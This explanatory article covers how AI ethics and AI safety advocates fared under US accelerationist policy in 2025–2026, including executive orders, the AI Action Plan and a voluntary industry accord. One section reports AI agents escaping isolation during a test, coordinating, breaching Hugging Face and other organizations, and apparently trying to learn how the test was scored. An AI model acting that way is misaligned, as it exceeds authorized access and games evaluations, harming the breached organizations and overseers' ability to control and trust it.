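# AI Ethics and AI Safety Advocates under Accelerationist US Politics, 2025–2026

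## The two camps and their quarrel before 2025

AI ethics and AI safety are overlapping fields of research and advocacy concerned with the harm artificial intelligence (AI) can do. People in AI ethics work mostly on harms that existing systems already cause, such as surveillance, the exploitation of workers, and discrimination in hiring, lending and policing. People in AI safety work mostly on catastrophes that more capable systems might cause, through misuse or loss of human control. Both groups want governments to regulate AI companies, yet they often attacked each other in 2023 and 2024. In January 2025 a US administration took office that favored fast, lightly regulated AI development and had little patience with either group. Whether having a common opponent brought them together depends partly on why they had disagreed.

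### Who belongs to each camp

The Distributed AI Research Institute (DAIR) is typical of the ethics camp. Timnit Gebru, a computer scientist, studied the harms of large language models at Google until the company pushed her out in 2020. She founded DAIR a year later with grants from funders including the Ford and MacArthur foundations. In a statement of March 31, DAIR (2023) called for laws that would make AI companies disclose their training data and model architectures and hold them accountable for their products' outputs. It also wanted the people affected by AI to have a say, including traumatized content moderators, gig workers, and artists whose work companies had taken. The AI Now Institute in New York, which studies the social consequences of AI, and many civil-rights groups belong to the same camp.

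On the safety side, the Future of Life Institute has worked since 2014 on extreme risks from new technologies. Its largest listed donor in 2021 was the Musk Foundation, which gave about €3.5 million, according to PC Gamer's *That Musk-signed open letter calling for a pause on AI development*. In March 2023, the institute's open letter *Pause Giant AI Experiments* called on all laboratories to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4, then OpenAI's best model, for at least six months, and on governments to step in if the laboratories would not. It also called for new regulators, independent audits, liability for harm, watermarks on synthetic media, and tracking of large pools of computing power.

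The Center for AI Safety, a San Francisco nonprofit, followed in May with a one-sentence statement that the world should make preventing human extinction by AI "a global priority", as it should with pandemics and nuclear war. The signatories named in the center's *AI Extinction Statement Press Release* (2023) include the AI pioneers Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio and the chief executives of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic. The center has received grants from Open Philanthropy, a grantmaker with roots in effective altruism, the philanthropic movement that funds much AI safety work. Bordelon (2023) reported in Politico's *How a billionaire-backed network of AI advisers took over Washington* that most of Open Philanthropy's money comes from the Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz and his wife, Cari Tuna.

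Many people fit neither description. Bristow, Thorburn and Acosta-Navas (2023), in *Views on AI aren’t binary — they’re plural*, list questions on which opinions cut across the divide, such as whether recent models are a real step change and whether open-source models are dangerous. They also object to the names "ethics" and "safety". Someone arrested because of a biased system has a safety problem, and a duty to protect future generations is an ethical claim. "Near-term" and "long-term" are also inaccurate, since discrimination will persist for decades and loss of control may do serious damage within ten years. The labels work as long as they describe a difference of emphasis.

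### The distraction charge and the reply

The pause letter turned long-standing tension between the two camps into a public dispute. The Future of Life Institute had supported the letter by citing *On the Dangers of Stochastic Parrots*, a 2021 paper on large language models by Gebru, Emily Bender, Angelina McMillan-Major and Margaret Mitchell, who responded with the DAIR statement. They agreed with some of the letter's recommendations, including watermarks, which they had proposed themselves. But they rejected its talk of "powerful digital minds", arguing that it exaggerates what the systems can do and shifts responsibility from the builders to the machine. They traced this language to longtermism, the view that the interests of people in the far future should weigh heavily in present choices, and said this ideology ignored the harm AI companies were already doing. "Ignoring active harms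 right now is a privilege that some of us don't have," Mitchell said (Reuters, *AI experts disown Musk-backed campaign citing their research*, 2023).

Some of the quarrel was personal, and with reason. Mitchell, who had helped lead AI ethics work at Google, told Fortune (2023) how much it upset her that Hinton, now famous for his warnings about AI, had not spoken out while he held a powerful position there, especially after the company ousted Gebru.

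The extinction statement also drew a more measured objection about urgency. *Is Avoiding Extinction from AI Really an Urgent Priority?* (2023), an essay on the website of the research group fast.ai, argues that if the signatories thought existing systems or their immediate successors might kill everyone, the executives among them should have shut down their data centers and handed everything to national governments. Otherwise, the essay argues, it was hard to see why extinction was as pressing as the pandemic, the nuclear danger in Ukraine or climate change.

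Other critics asked who profits from talk of an AI doomsday. A 2023 *Nature* editorial, *Stop talking about tomorrow’s AI doomsday when AI poses risks today*, argued that the image of an all-powerful machine spurs countries to race for it, which brings companies investment and weakens the case for regulating them. It said such talk also lets a narrow group of executives and technologists dominate the debate. By October, critics had turned to staffing. Bordelon reported that Open Philanthropy was paying the salaries of more than a dozen AI fellows in congressional offices, federal agencies and think tanks, and that the wider network's focus on an AI apocalypse could crowd out other concerns. Lazzaro (2023), in *The truth about how the AI sausage is being made in Washington*, named OpenAI and Anthropic among the firms with ties to Open Philanthropy.

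Safety advocates mostly answered that one can address both current harms and future risks. The Future of Life Institute's *FAQs about FLI's Open Letter Calling for a Pause* (2023) listed discrimination, misinformation and damage to workers as harms that deserve attention, and called the two sets of problems "not mutually exclusive". In *AI Poses Doomsday Risks*, Brauner and Chan (2023) noted that Hinton expected AI to surpass human abilities within five to 20 years, and argued that 20 years is little time to build global institutions.

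But many in the camp did rank the risks. Hinton called the replacement of humans by smarter machines "a more serious threat to humanity than bias and discrimination", though he added that people must confront bias urgently. *On the troubled relation between AI ethics and AI safety* (Häggström, 2024) quotes the remark in full and complains that Gebru and a co-author cut its ending. The argument for this ranking is that even a modest probability of a catastrophe that would kill everyone outweighs a great deal of smaller harm. *Nature and the Machines* (Price and Connelly, 2023) accordingly faulted the Nature editorial for ignoring the consequences of being wrong. Bristow and colleagues record a cruder version of the argument, which compares work on present harms to rearranging deck chairs on the Titanic, and report that some safety advocates dismissed such harms as "pet issues".

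Häggström, a mathematician, had expected both sides to be telling each other to be quiet, but he found that such calls came overwhelmingly from the ethics camp. He writes from the safety side, so his impression deserves some caution. Also, people whom governments already listen to have less need to tell others to be quiet.

### What the disagreement was about

Most of this disagreement comes from a dispute about probability. In Häggström's account of the safety argument, it is possible to build machines far better than humans at the skills that matter for taking power, and this may happen fairly soon. Unless developers solve alignment, the problem of making an AI system pursue the goals and respect the limits they intend, such machines may have goals that conflict with human welfare. Anyone who accepts these premises will find it reckless to drop the subject. According to Bristow and colleagues,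 the ethics camp generally considers the chance of uncontrollable AI in the foreseeable future negligible, which would make work on it a waste of time. The camps also differ in their values. Safety researchers tend to count total welfare, including that of future people, while ethics researchers give priority to those who carry the heaviest burdens now.

Brauner and Chan tried to get past the dispute by pointing to shared causes. Their best example is an algorithm for directing health care to the neediest patients. Its designers used the cost of care as a proxy for need. Because of racism in medicine, less had been spent on Black patients, so the algorithm discriminated against them. A safety researcher sees a small-scale case of the alignment problem, since the algorithm did what it was designed to do but had the wrong target. An ethics researcher can reply that the underlying cause was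 unequal medicine, which better-specified goals would not have fixed.

The charge of distraction is partly testable. Häggström notes that concern about one risk need not reduce attention to others, because alarm about extinction might make people care more about AI in general. *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* (Hoes and Gilardi, 2025) reports three online experiments in the United States and Britain, with more than 10,000 participants according to the University of Zurich's *Current AI Risks More Alarming than Apocalyptic Future Scenarios*. Some participants read headlines about AI as a catastrophic risk, others about discrimination or misinformation, and others about benefits. The catastrophe headlines raised fear of catastrophe, but people stayed more worried about biased decisions and lost jobs. This counts against the idea that doomsday coverage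 draws the public's attention away from immediate harms. It does little to answer Bordelon's point, because a congressional office, unlike a newspaper reader, has to divide a limited number of staff and hours among issues.

### Accelerationism and the case for a truce

A third group, the accelerationists, opposed both camps. They think companies should develop AI as fast as possible, with few legal restraints, and regard overregulation as the main danger because it might delay or prevent AI's benefits. Häggström observes that commentators had paired the three groups in every possible way. In a public debate in June 2023, the accelerationist Yann LeCun and the ethics-minded computer scientist Melanie Mitchell argued together that AI poses no existential risk. The philosopher Émile Torres groups safety advocates with accelerationists because both descend from the same futurist movements and,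 in Torres's view, would race for superintelligence together once they thought alignment was solved. Häggström favors an alliance of ethics and safety advocates against the accelerationists.

Companies had an interest in preventing that last alliance. Transformer's *The “ethics vs safety” fight misses the real enemy*, a newsletter article by a member of the safety community, reports that Meta alone had thirty lobbyists working on AI and that IBM had about ten doing so full-time. It also notes that Meta's Nick Clegg urged people to worry about "current problems" and leave "speculative future risks" aside. An executive could use the ethics camp's argument against the safety camp, much as the heads of three laboratories had signed the extinction statement while racing to develop AI.

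Arnold and Toner, two analysts at Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, made the fullest proposal for a truce in *AI Regulation's Champions Can Seize Common Ground—or Be Swept Aside* (August 2024). They warned that the feud was weakening opposition to technology lobbyists. They also noted that investors were already attacking both camps, citing a manifesto popular in Silicon Valley that listed "existential risk" and "tech ethics" under the heading "The Enemy".

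They then named policies that each side could support for its own reasons. The government needs AI expertise, which means better pay, properly funded agencies and faster hiring. It also needs ways to measure what AI systems can do, and independent auditors to apply them, because developers mostly test their own products with methods nobody can reproduce. The federal government could start by buying only certified systems for some uses. A public body should track AI incidents and have the power to investigate them, as in aviation. Developers of high-stakes systems should disclose their training data, internal test results and risk management. The law should make developers of unreasonably dangerous AI pay for the damage it causes.

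Arnold and Toner conceded that this was not a complete agenda. The harder problem is that the two camps share tools, such as audits, rather than priorities. An auditor can test a hiring program for racial bias or test whether a chatbot helps with biological weapons, but legislators who can pass only one audit bill have to choose which it covers. The camps also differed politically, as the ethics camp's concerns about race and labor echoed those of the left, while many safety advocates were closer to techno-libertarians or national-security hawks.

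### Executive orders, state laws and preemption

Much of what happened after January 2025 depended on the limits of presidential power. A president can use an executive order to direct how federal agencies buy and use AI, what they study, and how they apply powers that Congress has already given them. President Biden made much of his AI policy this way in October 2023. A president cannot use an order to spend money that Congress has not appropriated, impose duties on private companies without some basis in existing law, or repeal a state statute. The next president can revoke an order by signing a new one.

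States can regulate AI without permission from Congress. The Constitution leaves them broad power to protect their residents' health, safety and welfare, and they already write much of consumer, employment and insurance law. Congress had also left them plenty of room to regulate AI. Its members had introduced dozens of AI bills by August 2024, but Arnold and Toner found that most had made no progress. Advocates who wanted binding rules therefore had good reason to seek them from state governments.

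Preemption occurs when federal law displaces state law. The Constitution makes valid federal law supreme, so Congress can override the states on a subject within its powers, either by saying so in a statute or by passing a law that conflicts with state rules. Some federal laws set a floor, which displaces only weaker state rules. States may, for example, set a minimum wage higher than the federal one. Other federal laws set a ceiling, which bars states from going further, as with nutrition labels on packaged food. Congress can also forbid states to enforce their own rules without setting federal ones in their place, as a moratorium on state AI laws would do. Because Congress can choose which subjects to preempt, a bill may threaten the state laws one camp supports and spare those the other supports.

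### Joint action, parallel action and rivalry

Relations between the camps can take three forms. One is joint action, in which organizations from both camps share drafting, staff, money or strategy. There was a little of this even in 2023. That October, the Future of Life Institute and Encode Justice, a youth group that began by campaigning against algorithmic bias, published a joint letter on AI licensing that set out three US policies meant to address present and future harms together.

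In parallel action, the camps pursue the same target through separate campaigns. According to Transformer, both camps supported the EU's AI Act and Biden's order, which they could do without any contact. In rivalry, they make opposing demands or compete for the same ally or funds, as in the dispute over who was staffing Congress. An open letter signed by people from both camps is weak evidence of joint action unless someone from each camp helped write it or organize the campaign. The same two groups can work together on one bill and compete over another.

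## The repeal of Biden's AI order and what outlived it

Until January 2025, AI ethics and AI safety advocates both had a stake in Executive Order 14110, which President Biden signed on October 30, 2023. The order was published in the Federal Register as *Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy Development and Use of Artificial Intelligence* (2023), and its guiding principles include the security of AI systems, support for workers, civil rights and consumer protection. The two camps got different kinds of things from the order, which affected what each lost when President Trump revoked it.

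### What each camp got from the order

Section 4.2 was the key part for the safety camp. It directed the Secretary of Commerce to make companies report on their most powerful models. The section covered any "dual-use foundation model", meaning a large general-purpose model that could, for example, help amateurs make biological weapons, find and exploit software flaws automatically, or evade human control through deception. Until the Commerce Department set a technical definition, the threshold was 10²⁶ computing operations in training, or 10²³ for models trained mainly on biological sequence data.

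Developers above the threshold had to tell the government about their current and planned training, who held the model's weights (the numbers that determine its outputs) and how they protected them. They also had to share the results of red-team tests, in which testers attack a system to find its flaws. Owners of very large computing clusters had to report their location and computing power, a requirement close to the tracking the pause letter had called for. The order also told agencies that fund life-sciences research to make grantees buy synthetic DNA only from suppliers that screen orders for dangerous sequences.

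The order dealt with the ethics camp's concerns in sections 6 to 8. The Attorney General had 90 days to convene the heads of the federal civil-rights offices, and a year to report on AI in sentencing, parole, police surveillance and crime forecasting. The Labor Department was to advise federal contractors on discrimination in AI hiring tools, and to make clear that employers who monitor staff with AI must still pay them for all the hours they work. The housing department was to issue guidance on tenant-screening systems. A plan for public benefits was to promote appeals to human reviewers for people an algorithm had turned down.

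The two agendas overlapped in a few places. The order's definition of red-teaming covered "harmful or discriminatory outputs" as well as misuse and unforeseen behavior, so one test could serve both groups. Section 10.1 called for minimum practices wherever the government's use of AI affected people's rights or safety. Agencies would have to look for algorithmic discrimination, tell people when AI was being used, monitor the systems, and offer human review of adverse decisions.

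But only the safety camp got a substantial new duty on private companies. Section 4.2 could impose one because it drew on the Defense Production Act, which gives the president powers over industry for the national defense. The civil-rights sections mostly called for meetings, reports and guidance on existing laws, and the order only "encouraged" independent regulators to protect consumers. The next president could cancel the safety camp's strong rule with a signature, while the ethics camp's weaker provisions had decades of civil-rights law behind them.

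### Two orders, three days apart

Trump revoked Executive Order 14110 on January 20, 2025, his first day back in office, through Executive Order 14148. The White House's *Initial Rescissions of Harmful Executive Orders and Actions* (2025) lists 78 revoked executive actions, with the AI order between an order on vaccinating federal workers and one on sanctions in the West Bank. Its opening section attacks diversity programs, border policy and "climate extremism" but does not mention AI.

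The same list revoked two orders on which the civil-rights part of Order 14110 relied, one on racial equity and one on policing, but not a 1980 order on coordinating nondiscrimination law that Order 14110 also cites. The legal basis for the security part's provisions on cloud-computing companies remained in place. Those provisions rested on a national emergency over cyberattacks, declared in 2015, and Trump wrote to the Speaker of the House in March 2025 that this emergency "remains in effect". The list also omitted Biden's order on AI infrastructure, then a week old, which lasted until July 23, 2025, according to the notes in CounselStack's *15 U.S.C. · Chapter 119*.

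Executive Order 14179 followed on January 23. Most of it, as printed in the Federal Register (2025), is about what to do after the repeal. It sets a policy to "sustain and enhance America's global AI dominance" for the sake of human flourishing, economic competitiveness and national security, and calls for AI systems "free from ideological bias or engineered social agendas". Its stated aims do not include safety or civil rights. The order is often credited with the repeal that preceded it, even by Trump. His December 2025 order against state AI laws, the White House's *Ensuring a National Policy Framework for Artificial Intelligence* (2025), cites Order 14179 as the basis on which he revoked Biden's "attempt to paralyze this industry".

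Three White House officials were to review everything agencies had done under Biden's order and identify whatever might obstruct the new policy. Agencies would then suspend, revise or rescind those actions where the law allowed, and grant exemptions in the meantime. The Office of Management and Budget (OMB), which oversees how agencies operate, had 60 days to revise two memoranda on the government's own use of AI. The three officials had 180 days to produce an action plan.

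Most of the deadlines in Order 14110 had passed by the time it was revoked, so revoking it could not undo reports that agencies had already written. It could end the continuing duties, most importantly the reporting by AI companies. Reviewers had fairly broad discretion in sorting through everything else.

### What became of the main provisions

| Provision | Before the repeal | After the repeal |
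|---|---|---|
| Reports on large training runs, red-team results and computing clusters | Mandatory for companies above the thresholds | Ended on January 20, 2025; the 2026 accord did not restore them |
| AI Safety Institute | A testing body within the Commerce Department | Became the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) in June 2025 |
| Federal agencies' own AI use | Minimum practices for uses affecting rights or safety, including checks for discrimination | New memoranda in April 2025 kept testing, human oversight and appeals, but dropped the specific duty to check for discrimination |
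| NIST's AI risk framework | Voluntary guidance, older than the order | Still available; a revision to cut references to diversity, misinformation and climate change was unfinished in August 2026 |
| Civil-rights enforcement | Coordination among agencies and guidance on existing law | An April 2025 order gave disparate-impact cases low priority; the statutes stayed |
| Worker protections | Guidance on surveillance, displacement and pay | The 2025 Action Plan emphasized retraining |
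| Screening of synthetic DNA orders | A condition of federal research funding | The Action Plan called for a similar condition |

The reporting requirement for companies was the easiest part of the order to end. The Commerce Department had proposed a permanent rule in September 2024 but had not finalized it, so the new administration had no regulation to repeal.

Order 14110 did not mention the AI Safety Institute. The Commerce Department set it up shortly afterwards inside the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), which the order had given much of the work on testing. According to the AI Governance Handbook's *US Federal*, the institute's mission moved toward standards, national security and competitiveness when it became CAISI. Dropping "safety" from the name was an obvious signal of that shift, but the government still had a body to test advanced models.

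The rules on agencies' own use of AI are probably the best example of a rights protection that lasted. In April 2025 OMB replaced the Biden memoranda with two of its own, M-25-21 and M-25-22. M-25-21 merges the old categories of "rights-impacting" and "safety-impacting" AI into one, "high-impact" AI, which includes systems whose output is a main basis for decisions with significant effects on someone's civil rights, health, or access to housing, credit or government services. Agencies must test such a system before using it, assess its likely impact, monitor it, keep people in charge of it and give those affected a way to appeal to a human. However, an agency's chief AI officer can waive these minimum practices for a particular system. M-25-21 also has no equivalent of the Biden-era duty to look for algorithmic discrimination and reduce it, so agencies have no specific duty to check whether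 a system's errors fall mostly on one group.

That gap matters more because Trump also moved to weaken enforcement of disparate-impact liability, the doctrine that a neutral practice can be unlawful if it disproportionately harms a protected group without adequate justification. Executive Order 14281, *Restoring Equality of Opportunity and Meritocracy*, which he signed on April 23, 2025, directed agencies to give such cases low priority and to review the ones they already had.

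The doctrine is especially important for AI because there is seldom evidence that anyone intended software to discriminate. For example, the discrimination in the health-care algorithm that disadvantaged Black patients showed up only in its results. If federal investigators stop looking at results, they will miss most cases like this.

Still, a president cannot repeal a statute. The AI Governance Handbook lists Title VII, the main federal law against job discrimination, among the laws that still apply to AI, along with those on disability, age, credit reports and lending. Title VII itself provides for disparate-impact claims, and workers can bring them in court without the administration's support. But these claims are much harder to bring without the government's investigators, particularly when the evidence is inside a vendor's software.

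NIST's *Artificial Intelligence Risk Management Framework (AI RMF 1.0)* (2023) came out nine months before Biden's order and is voluntary, so the repeal did not affect it. At its launch, Deputy Commerce Secretary Don Graves said it should advance "civil rights, civil liberties and equity for all", according to NIST. In July 2025 the administration assigned NIST to remove the framework's references to misinformation, to diversity, equity and inclusion, and to climate change.

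A year later this was unfinished. In July 2026 the core of the framework on NIST's website still called for companies to prioritize "workforce diversity, equity, inclusion, and accessibility processes" when managing AI risks. Meanwhile, NIST had started on new security guidance. KPMG describes a preliminary draft on AI cybersecurity, and in April 2026 NIST released a concept note on AI in critical infrastructure, announced on its *AI Risk Management Framework* page.

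### The Action Plan of July 2025

On July 23, 2025, the White House released the plan that Order 14179 had called for. *White House releases “America’s AI Action Plan”* (2025), a client note from the law firm McDermott Will & Schulte, describes it as a set of "nonbinding policy goals". Safety researchers who had expected nothing from the administration found much to like in it.

*America's AI Action Plan* includes a section on investing in "AI Interpretability, Control, and Robustness Breakthroughs". Interpretability research studies how a model arrives at its outputs, and control research aims to keep a system within limits even if it does not behave as intended. Other sections cover evaluations, national security risks in the most advanced models, biosecurity, and the government's ability to respond to AI incidents. According to the encyclopedia article *AI Action Plan*, the plan assigned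 DARPA, the military's research agency, to start a program on interpretability and control with CAISI and the National Science Foundation. It also assigned NIST and CAISI to publish guidelines for evaluating AI systems.

The Federation of American Scientists called the research agenda ambitious and said it echoed earlier proposals, including those on robustness and evaluation. Americans for Responsible Innovation, an advocacy group, considered the interpretability research central to the plan and much of the rest part of an emerging bipartisan consensus. It objected to provisions that would limit funding for states with "onerous" AI laws and require the government to buy only "objective" language models, because they could deepen partisan divisions.

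The plan offered the ethics camp much less. None of its headings mentions civil rights. One covers workers, but AGORA's *2025 AI Action Plan*, an entry in a database of AI policies, describes retraining, whereas Biden's order had also covered surveillance and unpaid hours. The heading on synthetic media concerns deepfakes in court, a harm that both camps take seriously. The plan also contains the instruction to NIST about diversity and misinformation. The White House issued the plan together with an order against "woke AI" in federal purchasing.

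Even the plan's safety provisions were weaker than those they replaced. Order 14110 required companies to give the government their test results, whereas the plan would have CAISI examine the most advanced models in partnership with developers, who could decline. This may work well enough while companies want the government's goodwill, but it gives the government no way to learn about a model whose developer does not want to disclose it.

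### Agents, an accord and a task force

The government's view of AI risk changed again in the summer of 2026, after AI agents, programs that carry out long tasks with little supervision, broke into other organizations' computer systems. In July OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, during a test of their hacking skills. METR, which evaluates AI systems, investigated and found that about 700 of some 1,200 agents had joined the attack (*Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration...*, 2026). The agents were supposed to be isolated from one another but had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files. METR thought they were mainly trying to learn how the test was scored.

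At the end of that month, Anthropic disclosed that its models had breached three organizations during badly configured tests (Anadolu Agency, 2026, *Anthropic says Claude models breached 3 organizations during cybersecurity tests*).

The incidents raised both the safety camp's concerns and the administration's. The agents had gone beyond what their developers intended, which is a failure of control, and they had done it by hacking, which security officials understand. According to an AFP report in the Khaleej Times, *Trump names national intelligence chief* (2026), the incidents strengthened concerns in Washington, where lawmakers already faced pressure to slow AI down from voters who feared losing their jobs.

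Trump's response was a voluntary agreement. On September 29 he presented the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which executives from Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and Nvidia had signed. Business Standard's *US AI accord* describes four layers of control:

1. Each company monitors its models' capabilities and alignment during training and deployment, particularly for cyber, biological and chemical threats, and ensures that they do not break into other systems.
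2. An internal team checks that this monitoring works and that the company fixes any problems.
3. An external auditor or evaluator checks it again.
4. An independent committee of the company's board receives the reports of both and oversees the repairs.

The commitment to outside auditors improves on companies assessing themselves, which Arnold and Toner had complained about in 2024. But the accord names no common auditor and sets no testing method, so each company can choose a lenient auditor and an easy test. It also sets no penalty for violations. Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, summed up the terms as "Press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves." Hindustan Times' *Multiple AI CEOs met Trump. Only 6 signed his ‘super intelligence’ accord* reports that Trump called the accord "morally binding" and that Microsoft's chief executive,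 Satya Nadella, attended the meeting without signing. The text leaves open the possibility of its measures later becoming law.

On the same day, Trump ordered agencies to write "Super Intelligence" instead of "Artificial Intelligence" wherever the law permits, and asked for a federal definition of the new term within 60 days. Eastern Eye's *Trump’s AI power move* points out that the renaming did not change the technology.

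Five days later he created a "Super Intelligence Force" under Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence. Its other leaders are the chairman of the Federal Trade Commission, the Pentagon's head of research and engineering, and the director of the federal personnel office. According to Cybernews' *Trump announces “Super Intelligence Force” to ensure America dominates in AI*, which cites the Wall Street Journal's account of the charter, the group will review how the government learns of AI breaches and other incidents, and will recommend ways to improve the federal response under existing powers. The group's report on AI's risks and opportunities, and on the proper role of the federal government, is due after 120 days, around the start of February 2027.

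Order 14110 had given the government regular information about the most powerful models until Trump ended that. The task force's review of incident reporting could recommend restoring some of it, but Clayton, who leads the task force, is unlikely to support anything that slows development. He had called the technology a "national security issue" and rejected the idea of a pause, according to WKNO's *Trump names national intelligence chief Jay Clayton as new AI czar* (2026). David Sacks, an investor and Trump's first AI adviser, was more sympathetic to a slowdown, but told the companies to "stop pretending you need anyone else's permission".

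These measures restored no rights provisions. The accord covers cyber, biological and chemical threats and unauthorized access, and an auditor could approve a company's controls without testing a model for racial bias. None of the task force's leaders come from the Justice Department's civil-rights division or the Labor Department.

At best, the ethics camp can point to Trump's announcement that the force will coordinate the government's dealings with consumers, public-interest groups and religious organizations, and to the presence of the Federal Trade Commission, whose work includes consumer protection. These give the camp chances to be heard but do not amount to protections.

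### Did safety survive as national security?

Safety may have survived largely because its advocates and officials could recast it as national security, which was harder to do with civil rights. CAISI's new mission, the biosecurity work and the wording of the accord all fit this explanation. Even loss of control, the most speculative of the safety camp's concerns in 2023, entered the accord mainly as a problem of unauthorized hacking.

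National security language did not protect the reporting rule in section 4.2. The rule rested on the Defense Production Act, cited the national defense, and covered biological weapons and cyberattacks, but Trump revoked it on his first day back in office. The Action Plan also weakens the theory that security language protects safety measures, because it puts interpretability, control and evaluations under the heading of accelerating innovation. Some safety research seems to have survived because officials thought that more reliable systems would be more useful.

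A better predictor of what survived is whether a measure placed duties on AI companies. The administration's policy included research programs, voluntary testing, guidance and a pledge without penalties, but not compulsory reporting. This distinction also helps explain what was left of the rights agenda. The rules on agencies' own AI bind the government and place relatively little burden on developers. The civil-rights statutes bind companies, but only Congress can repeal them.

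Safety measures usually survived if they were voluntary, but voluntary measures on discrimination could still be targeted because of their subject. The references to diversity in NIST's framework placed no duty on anyone, yet the administration wanted them removed. The order on disparate impact went further by telling agencies to give low priority to enforcing existing laws.

The repeal therefore left the two camps with different reasons to deal with Washington. Safety advocates still had a testing body, officials who shared some of their vocabulary, and proposals they could sincerely praise. Civil-rights groups could turn to courts and older statutes, but they faced an administration that regarded much of their agenda as the problem. In a joint federal campaign, the safety camp would have risked its access for a cause the White House disliked. Neither camp had an AI-specific federal rule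 that would bind private developers against their will, so both had to look to the states for binding rules.

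## How "woke AI" and "doomers" became one target

In 2023, AI ethics and AI safety advocates insisted that they had little in common, but many accelerationists thought the two groups were doing the same thing. In their view, an engineer who trains a chatbot to avoid racial stereotypes and one who trains it to refuse questions about lethal viruses are both deciding what the public may ask and be told. The argument grew out of complaints about social media. By the end of 2025, it was part of federal purchasing policy, and Trump's advisers were attacking safety advocates in similar terms.

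### From content moderation to AI

Marc Andreessen, co-founder of the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz, set out the argument in his June 2023 essay *Why AI Will Save the World*. According to Fortune (2023), he accused "a small and isolated coterie of partisan social engineers" of trying to impose its views on a technology likely to become "the control layer for everything in the world". If people come to study, work and shop through AI, whoever sets a model's rules has some power over how they do those things.

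Aktagon's *Why AI Will Save the World* (2026) summarizes the essay, in which Andreessen compared AI alignment to the fights over "trust and safety", social media platforms' name for their work on harmful posts. He argued that once a company has a system for restricting content, government agencies and activist groups will keep demanding that it restrict more.

Andreessen used "alignment" differently from safety researchers, by whose definition a model built to his taste would count as aligned. He was asking whose values a model should follow, which is a fair question and close to one DAIR was already asking.

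Andreessen also used terms from Prohibition to sort the supporters of regulation into "Baptists", who sincerely believe in the danger, and "bootleggers", who expect to profit from the restrictions. But he accepted one of the usual warnings. Marginal Revolution's *Marc Andreessen on AI safety and AI for the world* (2023) quotes him agreeing that AI will help criminals, terrorists and hostile governments do harm.

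That October he published the manifesto whose list of enemies Arnold and Toner would cite in their proposal for a truce. Axios' *Marc Andreessen's AI manifesto hurts his own cause* (2023) reported that the list included "trust and safety", "sustainability" and "risk management" alongside the two camps' concerns. Andreessen wrote that his enemies were bad ideas and not bad people. But he also called slowing AI "a form of murder", according to 404 Media, because he expected the technology to prevent deaths from car crashes, pandemics and many other causes. He had not yet claimed that the two camps were working together, but he thought both belonged to a much larger movement against growth.

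Republicans in Congress also alleged a history of government pressure to censor. In May 2024 the House Judiciary Committee and its subcommittee on the "weaponization" of government published *The Censorship-Industrial Complex*, a report accusing Biden's White House of coercing Facebook, Google and Amazon into removing books, videos and posts, as summarized in the committee's *Weaponization Committee Exposes the Biden White House Censorship Regime in New Report* (2024). In December the subcommittee alleged that the administration was also funding AI censorship tools and pressing developers to suppress content, according to *Rep. Hageman Introduces Bill to Hold Federal Employees Accountable for AI Censorship*, a release from Rep. Harriet Hageman's office announcing a 2026 bill to give Americans a remedy for such censorship.

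A Senate Commerce Committee document urged lawmakers to remember the history of the cybersecurity agency CISA before creating an agency for AI. Congress had created CISA with broad bipartisan support to protect national security, but according to the committee, the agency had turned to policing speech. The comparison was especially awkward for the safety camp because many safety advocates wanted an AI agency, and national security was their best argument for it.

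### The order on "woke AI"

Trump turned the complaint about "woke" AI into policy on July 23, 2025, when he signed an executive order to bar it from federal funding. The White House published its AI Action Plan the same day. At the signing, Trump said Americans did not want "woke Marxist lunacy" in AI models, according to Axios' *Trump signs executive order to bar "woke" AI from federal dollars* (2025).

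Executive Order 14319, published as the White House's *Preventing Woke AI in the Federal Government* (2025), applies to large language models that federal agencies buy. It describes diversity, equity and inclusion (DEI) as an "existential threat to reliable AI" and defines DEI broadly enough to cover both distorted facts about race and the concept of unconscious bias. It gives three examples without naming the models:

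- One model changed the race or sex of popes, Founding Fathers and Vikings in its images.
- Another refused to produce images celebrating the achievements of white people but did so for other races.
- A third told a user not to "misgender" someone even to stop a nuclear apocalypse.

The Viking images are also a decent example of a safety problem. The developer presumably wanted varied images of people in general, but the model produced them even where they were historically inaccurate. The health-care algorithm that used cost as a stand-in for need failed in a similar way.

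The order requires a model to be truthful and acknowledge uncertainty, and to be neutral. Under the neutrality requirement, developers may not deliberately build partisan judgments into a model's answers unless the user asks for them or can readily see them. Vendors can meet this requirement by disclosing documents such as the system prompt, the standing instructions a model receives before any user's question. If a vendor breaks the terms and does not fix the problem, the agency can end the contract and charge the vendor the cost of removing the model.

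In his order, Trump disclaims any general wish to regulate AI models sold to the public. The order could still affect those models, since a company may not want to maintain a separate version for the government.

The order does not mention catastrophic risk, and the Action Plan published that day supported some safety research. So in July 2025 official policy still distinguished between the two camps and targeted only AI ethics.

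Russell Vought, the head of OMB, issued the guidance for agencies on December 11, three weeks late. In it, the administration relied largely on the ethics camp's own tools to oppose "woke AI". *Increasing Public Trust in Artificial Intelligence Through Unbiased AI Principles* (Vought, 2025) tells agencies to request at least four things from vendors: an acceptable-use policy, a summary of the model such as a model card, materials for users, and a way to report biased answers. Mitchell, Gebru and several colleagues had proposed model cards while at Google. An agency that wants to know more can ask what the model's safety filters block and how it performed on bias tests, for example on pairs of prompts about political topics.

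Agencies can also ask whether a vendor changed its model to comply with the rules of any government other than the federal one, including state governments. The suspicion that state bias laws force models to distort their answers also underlies a preemption theory that Trump assigned to the Federal Trade Commission.

The guidance was otherwise milder than the order. Vought dropped the words "such as DEI" when he restated the neutrality rule, exempted national security systems but encouraged compliance, and set the memorandum to expire after two years unless OMB extends it.

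### The attacks on safety advocates

On October 14, 2025, Sacks, then Trump's AI adviser, attacked the safety camp by accusing Anthropic, a leading AI company that had made safety part of its identity. Replying to a post by its co-founder Jack Clark, he wrote that the company was "running a sophisticated regulatory capture strategy based on fear-mongering". He also blamed it for a "state regulatory frenzy" that he said was hurting startups, according to Pietsch (2025), in *Anthropic Is Running a Strategy Based on Fear-Mongering*. His charge was that Anthropic was bending regulation to its own advantage by frightening legislators into passing rules that it could afford to follow but smaller competitors could not.

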